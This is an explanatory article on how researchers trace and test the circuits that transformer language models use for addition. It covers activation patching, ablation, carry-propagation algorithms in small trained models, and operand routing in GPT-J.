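# How language models get from input tokens to output digits: tracing the circuits and testing them by intervention

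## How information moves through a transformer, and what an intervention tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every possible next piece of it. For "347 + 231 =" a capable model gives its highest score to "578", or to "5" if it writes numbers one digit at a time. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the model predicted text well. The procedure that produces the sum is somewhere in those weights, but no one programmed it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures. They usually study circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim carry out particular tasks.

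To study a circuit, researchers first trace where information enters the model, which parts it passes through and where it comes out. They then change values inside the running model and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct. Arithmetic suits both steps because every prompt has one right answer and researchers can change a single digit while leaving the rest of the prompt alone.

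### From tokens to an answer

These models are decoder-only transformers. They process text from left to right as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary, and predict the next token. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum above as its running example. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the sum is four tokens: "347", "+", "231" and "=". A token's place in the sequence is called its token position. The model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding.

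From there on the model keeps one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream, and circuit research still works with their picture of it. Every layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both take the stream as input and add their output back to it, so that at any one position

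h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the stream after layer l and h(0) is the embedding. Because layers only add, information written at an early layer persists until some later component cancels it. The order of the two parts varies. In Google's Gemma models the MLP comes after attention and can use its fresh output, while in the small research model Pythia-70m the two run side by side, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

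The MLP works on one position at a time, expanding the vector there into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, and mapping the result back into the stream. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in each layer. A head at "=" computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key and a value for "=" and every position to its left. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream at "=". If the query at "=" matches the key at "347", the head copies part of what the stream holds at "347" to "=".

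Layers also rescale the stream before using it, a step called normalisation, but they do this separately at each position. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its method on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so after "347 + 231 =" it could only predict what usually follows an equals sign.

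Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the stream at "347" can't hold anything about 231, and the earliest position where the two operands can meet is "231". Information about 347 can reach "=" directly or by way of "231". A head can use only what other positions hold when its own layer begins. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, but too late for the head to use. Indirect routes make attention patterns hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, so a head at "=" that attends to "231" may be collecting information about 347.

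After the last layer, the model normalises each stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a score that a final softmax turns into a probability. Only the logits at "=" decide the answer, so all the information needed from the operands must reach that position by the end of the last layer.

### How tokenisation changes the task

Llama 3 8B has "578" as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one forward pass (one run through all the layers). By the end of that pass, the stream at "=" must contain the results of 3 + 2, 4 + 3 and 7 + 1. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it receives eight tokens, "3", "4", "7", "+", "2", "3", "1" and "=", and its first pass produces only "5". The "7" and the "8" come from later passes, each with the previous digits added to the text. Baeumel and colleagues conclude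 that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks.

Producing one digit at a time is a smaller task, but finding the first digit of 347 + 261 still takes more than adding 3 and 2. The answer, 608, starts with 6 because the tens carry. In 347 + 253 = 600, the carry begins in the units. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons in Gemma 2 9B whose activity distinguishes the sums at each digit position. In the layers after the operands reach the final position, neurons sensitive to the hundreds made up 70 to 90 per cent of each layer on average. Neurons sensitive to the tens were numerous from layer 28 to layer 31, then became fewer, and no neurons passed the threshold for the units. This is consistent with a model that computes the digit it is about to write, checks the next one for a carry, and computes the rest later.

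A circuit found in one model family may therefore have no counterpart in another. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen split numbers into digits, while the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. If a tokeniser of the second kind cuts longer numbers from the left, "1234" becomes "123" and "4", and a token's position in the number no longer determines its place value. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, traced stereotyped arithmetic errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to this left-to-right cutting.

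The tokeniser also affects how a model represents numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenisers on six-digit addition. When the tokeniser split numbers into three-digit chunks, the model learned representations from which one can recover a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 and 10. When most six-digit numbers were single tokens, it learned no such representations.

### Reading and intervening

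Much of the evidence about how a model works internally comes from inspecting its activations, the values its components produce during a run, without changing them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. In *Convergent Evolution*, a linear probe on GPT-2's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 recovers the remainder modulo 10, which is the last digit, with a score of 99.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder modulo 3, the score is −3.5, no better than chance. The last digit is therefore available from the start of the computation, but the probe result doesn't establish whether GPT-2 uses it to add.

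The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. If "578" ranked first halfway through the network, the stream at that point would already favour the answer. Researchers also read attention patterns, which are the weights that heads give to each position. A quantity can show up in all these observations even if no later component uses it.

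Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place this distinction on a ladder borrowed from causal inference. Observations, on the lowest rung, support claims about association. Interventions, on the second, support claims about an edit's average effect on the output across the prompts tested. The top rung is for counterfactual claims about what would have happened on one particular input. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Some of these mismatches may only reflect word choice, because they inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

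### Activation patching

To intervene, an experimenter overwrites an activation while the model is running and lets the rest of the pass go on as usual. The standard method is activation patching, also called interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure and its pitfalls in a guide that later work builds on, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

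1. A clean run on the prompt of interest, "347 + 231 =". The experimenter stores its activations. The answer is 578.
2. A corrupted run on a related prompt, such as "261 + 512 =", again with stored activations. The answer is 773.
3. A patched run, which repeats one of the two prompts but replaces the activation of a chosen component with the stored value from the other.

"Corrupted" is a conventional label, since 261 + 512 is a valid sum. The base prompt is the one that runs in the third step, and the source prompt supplies the replacement. Either prompt can be the base, so the method has two directions. In noising, the experimenter puts corrupted values into the clean run and looks for patches that destroy the answer 578. In denoising, the experimenter puts clean values into the corrupted run and looks for patches that restore 578.

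A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one head, or a single neuron's activation. Narrower variants replace only what one component sends to another (path patching) or only some directions of a vector (subspace patching).

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure of a patch's effect. Here, it is the logit of "578" minus that of "773". Components add their outputs to the stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so contributions to a logit difference roughly add up. Contributions to a probability do not, because adding 2 to one logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that merely damages the model lowers the logit of the favoured wrong answer, which raises the difference and looks like partial repair. Checking the two logits separately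 reveals this.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt of the same kind. Resample ablation is therefore a form of noising.

Zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later layers may depend on a component only for a large constant it always writes, so zeroing that component can wreck the output for reasons unrelated to addition. Replacing the component's output with its average reduces this problem, but the average can also be a value that never occurs. If a model represents the ten digits as points around a circle, for example, their mean is the centre, which represents no digit. Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that both zeros and means push a model too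 far from activations it could produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites that argument in favour of using values from other prompts, which requires someone to construct suitable prompts.

The choice of replacement values can change how well a circuit appears to work. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for subject–verb agreement from five Pythia models. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with resampled values, the circuits kept on average 89.5 to 93.8 per cent of the full models' accuracy. When they used zeros instead, accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51.

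### Two components, joined by AND or by OR

The two directions of patching can identify different components as important, and Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to explain why. Component C feeds the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B. A component has the value 1 if it carries the clean prompt's information and 0 if it carries the corrupted prompt's. The table gives the resulting value of C.

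| | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If C needs both A and B (an AND), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it because the other is still corrupted. If we patch one component at a time, noising therefore finds A, B and C, while denoising finds only C. If C needs only one of A and B (an OR), corrupting just one does no harm because the other is enough, but restoring either one repairs the behaviour. Denoising then finds all three components, while noising finds only C. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that the results differ because noising starts with every component at 1, while denoising starts with every component at 0.

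The sum behaves like an AND of its operands, because the original answer, 578, returns only when both are restored. If we restore only the information about the first operand in the run on "261 + 512 =", and the patch works perfectly, the model adds 347 and 512, and the answer is 859. An OR would arise if two heads each copied 347 to the "=" position and either copy were enough.

Redundancy of that kind occurs in practice. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that the task requires. Some backup heads become active only when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs their function. This compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70%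 of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for a noising experiment to detect.

Chen and colleagues add a third gate, the ADDER, in which A and B each contribute a share, so noising and denoising can each detect both. Many real cases should resemble it, because the residual stream is a sum. Chen and colleagues also propose running both methods and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs.

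The alternative is to patch components in combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. Patching a chosen pair is feasible and informative. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared patching two attention layers one at a time with patching both at once, in 185 runs across three models. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they expected between the two layers showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when both were patched together.

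### Necessity and sufficiency

In the patching literature, a component is treated as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a noising patch removes the component's clean information. It is treated as sufficient if restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND example, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR example.

A whole circuit is likewise necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter corrupts everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives this corruption, and papers use several formulas to measure it.

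Sufficiency is easy to over-interpret when the patched component sits late in the network, because a restored activation at layer 25, for example, reflects clean values from every earlier layer that fed into it. Copying the whole stream at "=" from just before the unembedding would restore 578 every time without showing where the addition took place. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes, while noising preserves the behaviour only if it leaves the full circuit clean.

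Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" more strictly. They hold that patching shows at most that a component is sufficient to control the behaviour. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, and establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed. They still regard testing both directions as a practical step towards it. Their objection is sound as a limit on wording, because a noising result shows only that the behaviour failed with one replacement on the prompts tested. A different replacement might have left the behaviour intact. The working definition remains usable if this condition is stated.

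Ablation and patching can also give different results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-block model, that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two prompts, while the effect of deleting it depends on its value on a single prompt. Neither quantity bounds the other. For example, if a component adds 5 to some direction of the residual stream on both prompts, deleting it removes that 5, but patching it replaces 5 with 5 and makes the component look irrelevant.

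### The source prompt sets the question

A patch can therefore detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, and the experimenter decides what differs. For the base prompt "347 + 231 =", each of these sources isolates something else:

| Source prompt | What changes | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| 261 + 231 = | the first operand | where the model carries the first operand |
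| 347 + 512 = | the second operand | where the model carries the second operand |
| 347 − 231 = | the operator | where addition and subtraction diverge |
| 348 + 230 = | both operands, but not the sum | operand information, as distinct from the finished sum |

The source in the last row can distinguish a site that carries the first operand from one that holds only the finished sum. A patch that transfers only the first operand makes the model add 348 and 231, so the answer becomes 579. A patch at a site that holds only the finished sum leaves the answer at 578. Patching from any of the four sources cannot identify the components that make the model answer with a number, because every prompt in the table engages them equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences like these for exploring a model. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies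 everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

To find where operands reach the last position, Baeumel and colleagues built pairs of sums that shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other, then patched the output of each layer's attention at "=". In Llama 3 8B, the answer shifted towards the source prompt's sum at layer 15 when the second operand differed, and at layer 16 when the first did. If the source prompt had changed both operands, a patch at either layer alone would have transferred only half of the difference, making the result less clear. Their pairs contained no carries, so the experiment did not test how the model handles a sum like 347 + 261.

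## Small transformers trained to add: which question digits reach which answer digit

Because of carries, an answer digit can depend on every column to its right. Researchers have traced carries most completely in small transformers they trained from scratch to do only arithmetic.

### One layer and three heads

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. A complete sequence, such as "54321+77779=132100", has 18 tokens, one per character. The model trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so memorised answers cannot explain its low error on the rest.

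People who add on paper start with the units, so they have each carry by the time they need it. The model outputs the leading digit first, before it has written anything for the columns to the right. Quirke and Barez therefore broke addition into subtasks that a model could carry out in any order. Call the two digits in a column D and D′:

- Base Add gives the column's sum without any carry, (D + D′) mod 10.
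- Make Carry checks whether D + D′ is at least 10.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether D + D′ is exactly 9.

A column that sums to 9 produces no carry of its own, but it passes on any carry that arrives from the right. An answer digit is then

A = (D + D′ + c) mod 10

where c is 1 if the next column to the right makes a carry, or if that column sums to 9 and the one beyond it makes a carry. Otherwise c is 0.

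The attention patterns suggested how the model computes this. Once the question is complete, each head attends to one pair of matching digits and moves one column to the right with every new token. At any given token, the three heads are on three neighbouring columns. Take the hundreds digit of 54321 + 77779 = 132100, which is 1:

| Column | Digits | What the head on this column supplies |
|---|---|---|
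| hundreds | 3 + 7 | Base Add gives 0 |
| tens | 2 + 7 | no carry, but the sum is 9 |
| units | 1 + 9 | a carry |

The units column produces a carry, the tens column passes it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 0 + 1 = 1. The thousands digit works the same way, one column further left. The tens and units digits depend on fewer columns. Quirke and Barez think the model uses a different and better method for the two leading digits, but they did not work out what it is.

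According to Quirke and Barez, the MLP at the same position combines the results from the three heads. The head on the digit's own column can supply ten values, the head on the next column three (a carry, a 9 or neither), and the head on the farthest column two. They propose that the MLP has memorised the right answer digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but say they have not proven this by experiment.

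### Testing the one-layer account

Quirke and Barez mean-ablated the residual stream at each token position in turn. Ablating the positions before "=" changed nothing. Ablating any one of the six positions from "=" onwards affected mainly the answer digit that the model outputs next. They concluded that the model starts calculating only when the question is complete, and that it computes each digit one step before outputting it.

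Both findings follow from the architecture. According to the appendix, which describes zero rather than mean ablation, the experiment overwrote the layer's final output. This model, like any one-layer transformer, has no later layer to read that output, so ablating it at a position can change only the prediction at that position. Ablating it before "=" therefore could not have changed an answer digit. Quirke and Barez describe starting the carries earlier as feasible, but the heads at the answer positions read only the embeddings of the question's tokens, so a carry computed at an earlier position could not have reached them.

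Ablating single heads gives better evidence, because the results could have contradicted the account. On questions without carries, the average loss was 0.05. Mean-ablating the head that attends to the digit's own column (the third head in the paper's numbering) raised it to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. An appendix reports different figures for a similar test (4.712 for the important head, 0.016 and 0.062 for the others) and numbers the important head differently, but the contrast is just as large. The model therefore depends on one head for the digit sums. The test shows less about the other two heads, because questions without carries don't need them.

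The most persuasive test relied on a weakness in the proposed method, whose rule for c reaches only two columns to the right. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the carry must pass through both columns to the thousands. When the model computes the thousands digit, its heads attend to the thousands, hundreds and tens, so the carry from the units is out of range. If the model uses this method, it should handle 45 + 55 = 100 but fail on 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke and Barez found low loss on sums of the first type and high loss on these longer cascades, even though they had made cascades more frequent in the training data.

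They then trained another one-layer model with a different random seed and optimiser, and with a "+" sign at the start of every answer. It performed the same subtasks and had the same weakness. But the clean division of work between heads depends partly on their choice of three heads. Models with two or four heads also learned the task, but one head in the two-head model attended to several digit pairs, while two heads in the four-head model attended to the same digits. Ablating either of those two heads raised the loss.

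Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, tested the role of an MLP directly in a different kind of model. These two-layer transformers added three-digit numbers, let every position attend to every other and produced all the answer digits at once. When Kruthoff zeroed the final MLP, the models still got digits that needed no carry right in 89 to 99 per cent of cases, but digits that needed one in at most 14 per cent. Nearly all the errors on the latter were exactly one too low, so the final MLP adds the carried one in these models. A head in the second layer helps to determine where the carry belongs. Without that head, the models still added every carry they should, but they often added one where none was due. These results support the idea that attention gathers the columns and an MLP applies the carry, though they don't confirm the table of 60 combinations.

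### Carrying across a row of nines

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set out to remove the cascade failure and then explain how the improved models avoid it. Their one-layer model got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong. In their example of a failed cascade, a one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The three-column rule explains the wrong 0 in the thousands but not the 9 in the hundreds, where the rule gives the correct 0.

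Adding heads, training more on hard sums, and putting extra tokens between the question and the answer all failed to help. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each, and a five-digit version of it made no mistakes in a million sums. Heads in the second layer can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions, so the model can start computing carries before the end of the question.

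From the trained models, Quirke and colleagues derived an algorithm that works from left to right. It sorts each column into one of three states:

- If the digits sum to 8 or less, a carry is impossible (0).
- If they sum to 10 or more, a carry is definite (1).
- If they sum to 9, a carry is possible (U, for uncertain) and depends on the column to the right.

The units column is never uncertain, because no carry can come from its right. The function TriAdd takes two neighbouring states, X on the left and Y on the right, and returns Y if X is uncertain and X otherwise.

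In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9 and the units sum to 13, so the states are U, U and 1. TriAdd(U, U) is U, and TriAdd(U, 1) is 1, so the carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds, and the answer, 1003, starts with 1. If the second number is 443, the units sum to 8 and the last state is 0. TriAdd(U, 0) is 0, and the answer is 998. The last digit of the question resolves any remaining uncertainty, so the algorithm has determined every carry by the "=" token. A Python version added a million pairs of numbers without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not whether the models use it.

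Quirke and colleagues examined 46 models, some of which also subtract. They searched each model for "nodes" (a head or an MLP at one token position) that could perform each subtask. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, and any node that used its result had to come later. For the three-state subtask, a candidate's outputs also had to fall into three clusters. They then ablated each candidate to check that the expected digits went wrong. They found every subtask in all 27 accurate models that could add, although the heads performing a given subtask varied between models.

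Ablating positions is informative in these models because a second layer can pass on information from earlier positions. In one five-digit model, ablating a first-layer head at the last digit of the question damaged the hundreds digit and the three above it, but not the tens or the units. At that position, the algorithm computes the carry from the tens into the hundreds, which can change only the hundreds digit and those to its left. After the "=", the nodes at each position were used for only one answer digit.

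Quirke and colleagues studied four models more closely with activation patching. A patch that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the expected answer digit, while control patches that left the carry the same did not flip it. The timing differed from the algorithm's. The models settle a long carry only at the answer position, using information from nodes near the end of the question. They call the "=" token "a depot, not the source". The lag was two tokens in models for five or six digits and three tokens in models for eight. The patches show that the carry arrives and takes effect, but they do not identify a single head that selects the column that determines the carry.

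They also tested whether the nodes they had found were enough. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and mean-ablated the rest, and the model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy. With resample ablation, it retained 62 per cent. With a random set of 48 nodes, it retained none under either method, so accuracy depends on which nodes are kept, not just how many.

In models that both add and subtract, the kept nodes preserved only 19 to 66 per cent of subtraction accuracy, depending on the model and the sign of the answer. The search had missed heads that back one another up (the OR pattern) because it ablated one node at a time. Restoring about ten nodes in the six-digit model restored subtraction accuracy to at least 94 per cent. Patching the backup heads as a group flipped the answer digit every time, while patching one alone had almost no effect.

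A patch aimed at a carry should leave the digits that the carry is added to unchanged. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) controlled for this in a six-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers, where carries can be as large as 30. They paired each base prompt with a source prompt that had a different carry into the column but, wherever possible, the same sum of digit products within it. Patching one column's carry succeeded in 85 to 95 per cent of cases with these pairs, and in about 10 per cent when they patched in an average over unmatched prompts.

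They also patched one layer at a time, at the position that predicts a given digit. For one middle column, the answer followed the source's carry in 46 per cent of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. A patch after the last layer succeeds by construction, so they count it only as a sanity check. For the next column to the left, the carry appeared first at a neighbouring answer position and later moved to the column's own position. Because both prompts have the same column sum, a successful patch cannot show whether it transferred the carry alone or the carry plus that sum.

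### Reading an activation through the inputs that produce it

All these studies looked for the parts of the model that handle subtasks or quantities listed in advance. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) starts from the activations instead. It interprets an activation by collecting the inputs that produce nearly the same activation and looking for what they share. For example, if a head's output hardly changes as long as the hundreds digits of the two numbers being added are 6 and 8, whatever the other digits are, then the output contains information about those two digits and little else.

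For an activation z, the method looks for the set of inputs x that satisfy

‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same place in the network. For addition, Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so an input belongs to the set if its activation differs from z by at most a tenth of z's length. Most tasks have far too many inputs to try them all. They therefore trained a second transformer, the decoder, to take an activation and write out inputs that could have caused it. They made its output more varied by adding noise, then ran every suggestion through the original model and measured the distance. A wrong suggestion cannot slip into the set this way, but the decoder might fail to suggest some inputs that belong. To check for that, they went through all 810,000 possible sums for eight activations and found no close input that the decoder was disproportionately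 unlikely to produce.

The model adds two numbers between 100 and 999. It has two layers with four heads each and gets 98 per cent of unseen sums right. Its answers have no leading zeros, so the second answer digit is the tens digit in 767 but the hundreds digit in 1516. The first digit distinguishes the two cases, because an answer starts with 1 exactly when it has four digits.

To trace the first answer digit, Huang and colleagues examined the heads at "=". For one head in the first layer, the matching inputs all had the same two hundreds digits, in either order, while their other digits varied freely. Two more heads also carried hundreds digits. The fourth carried the tens digits, but after its output was added to the others in the residual stream, only whether the tens made a carry still mattered. The second layer mostly passed this information on. Huang and colleagues combined such findings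 with the attention patterns to draw a flow diagram for each answer digit, showing which columns reach it and through which heads. From the second digit onwards, the routes depend on the length of the answer. For the second digit, they already differ in the first layer, because the model has the first digit as input. For the third digit, they differ only in the second layer.

Huang and colleagues checked the diagrams by patching. The source prompt differed from the base prompt in both digits of one column, which changed the answer digit under study. They patched one head after another, leaving the earlier patches in place, and measured each head's effect as the extra change in the logit difference. They did this once from the first layer upwards and once from the second layer downwards. If a second-layer head only passes on what first-layer heads bring, patching it should have a clear effect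 before they are patched and add nothing afterwards.

The results matched the diagrams. For the first answer digit, the heads that the diagram links to the hundreds had large effects when the hundreds changed, while the head that carries the tens had none. That head did have an effect when the tens changed. Across all the experiments, the largest effect from a head missing from its diagram was 5.92 per cent of the total, for the second digit of four-digit answers when the tens changed.

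The experiments on the first answer digit never varied the units, and the diagram for that digit has no route from them. But the model's errors come from the units. Every mistake Huang and colleagues examined was on a sum whose tens digits add up to 9, so that a carry from the units would run through to the hundreds. One sum in ten is of this kind, and the model gets about 80 per cent of those right, which accounts for its overall error rate of 2 per cent.

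The diagram explains why the model fails there, but not why it fails so rarely. With no information about the units, the model would be right only about half the time, so some information must get through. Huang and colleagues sometimes found imprecise information about the units digits in two second-layer heads. They left these irregular routes out of the diagram, which shows only the routes that almost always occur.

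### Information found and information used

Huang and colleagues note that their diagrams show the information they found in each activation, which the model may not use. At the "+" position, for example, the inputs with activations closest to that of 982 + 347 all began with 98, as if the position stored the first two digits. However, activations at this position barely vary. The largest distance between any two is only 0.0184, far below the threshold of 0.1. Replacing the activation with its mean had almost no effect on any answer digit.

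Attention patterns can mislead in the opposite direction. In one sum, a head at "=" attended almost entirely to an 8 in the tens place of one number. Yet its output also narrowed the other number's tens digit to 4 or more, which guarantees a carry. A smaller digit there would have changed how the head distributed its attention, so the attention weights carried information about that digit.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clearer gap between what a model represents and what it uses. Their ten-layer model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and outputs the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook formula is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. A linear probe at the token for D recovered the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect).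 That result alone suggests that the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with values from another prompt. In their test, values from a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, as they should have if the quotient travelled along this route. Values from a prompt with a different D switched the answer to that prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The route therefore carries D rather than the quotient, even though the quotient is present at its starting point. Parts of the formula were quite easy to read even from the untrained network, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the model has learned.

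### Why large pretrained models are harder

Small adding models allow checks that can't be done on a large model. Huang and colleagues could run every possible sum and had only eight heads to explain. Quirke and colleagues could train dozens of models and identify which features they shared and which varied. A head in the first layer reads individual tokens, so its attention pattern is a better guide to what it collects than a deeper head's pattern is.

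A small model can still be hard to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer models, each with one head per layer, that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary model spreads its attention widely. The other was trained to keep its attention sparse. Its first layer attends to the matching digits, and its second attends to the carry only when there is one.

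Kruthoff looked for similar patterns in three language models with 7 billion parameters and found between 164 and 239 heads in each that attend at least partly to matching digits. In Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, ablating the two most important of these heads cut accuracy on four-digit sums from 87 to 30 per cent. Kruthoff thinks a complete account of addition in such models is unlikely, because there are so many ways to carry out the steps and to move information between tokens. Separately from the digit sums, Baeumel and colleagues tested where such models store their carries.

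InversionView also takes more compute on larger models. When Huang and colleagues applied it to factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), they used a much larger decoder, examined only 25 attention heads and did not attempt a full account. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm carries over to large language models. Studies of those models usually start with a narrower question, such as at which layer an operand reaches the last position.

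## GPT-J: locating where operands arrive and where the result appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were the first to use interventions to locate where pretrained language models do arithmetic. They worked mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and repeated the main experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. In each GPT-J layer, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the information that attention moves to a position is available to MLPs only from the next layer on.

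### Prompt pairs

Each query asks for the result of one operation on two whole numbers. Each operator has six wordings, from "11 + 7 =" to "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", and two solved examples of the same operation precede the question. Operands and answers are between 1 and 300, where every number is a single token for GPT-J.

For each wording, Stolfo and colleagues drew 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in their operands. They patched the output of every attention module and every MLP at every token position, one at a time. Patching every neuron separately would have been impractical, since patching whole outputs already took about 15 hours on one GPU for each of the two component types.

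A second set of pairs keeps the operands and changes the operator, as in "the sum of 11 and 7" and "the product of 11 and 7".

### The indirect effect

Let r be the answer to the source prompt and r′ the answer to the base prompt. P is a probability in the ordinary run on the base prompt, and P* is the same probability after the patch. The indirect effect (IE) of the patched component is

IE = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

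The first term is the relative gain in the probability of the source's answer, and the second is the relative loss in the probability of the base's own answer. Suppose the source is 25 + 7, the base is 40 + 12, and a patch raises the probability of "32" from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers that of "52" from 0.60 to 0.40. The first term is 0.28 / 0.02 = 14, the second is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and the IE is their mean, 7.25.

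Nearly all of that comes from the small starting probability of "32". If it had started at 0.10 and gained the same 0.28, the first term would be 2.8 and the IE would be 1.65. A high IE also doesn't mean that the answer changed. In the first example, the model still gives "52" a higher probability than "32".

As a check, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the measurement with differences in log probability. The two terms are then 2.71 and 0.41, so the first is about 7 times the second instead of 28 times. The terms sum to the change in the logit difference between r and r′, because the normalising term of the softmax cancels. With this version, they found the same sites in GPT-J.

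That agreement was not guaranteed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL in which the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) still use the IE formula to rank neurons in Llama 3 models.

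### From the operands to the last token

When the operands differ, the large effects in GPT-J lie in three places:

- the first layer's MLP, at the tokens of the two operands
- attention at the last token, in layers 11 to 18
- MLPs at the last token in the middle and late layers, with a peak at layers 19 and 20

The first site is unsurprising, since the two prompts differ at exactly those tokens and the rest of the computation depends on them. When only the operator differs, this site moves to the operator's tokens, while the two sites at the last token don't move. The late MLP peak also appears for each of the four operations separately.

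Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result. The map alone doesn't establish this, because a late MLP could also have a large effect by just passing along operand information. To test it, they built pairs of prompts with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that holds only the sum between these prompts should have no effect.

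With these pairs, attention effects kept the same profile across layers, peaking at layer 13. MLP effects around layer 20 dropped sharply, and the MLP peak at the last token shifted earlier, to layers 14 to 18. To measure the drop, Stolfo and colleagues summed log(IE + 1) over all MLPs at all positions and computed the share from the later half of the layers at the last token.

| Model and task | Late MLPs' share, answers differ | Late MLPs' share, same answer |
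|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
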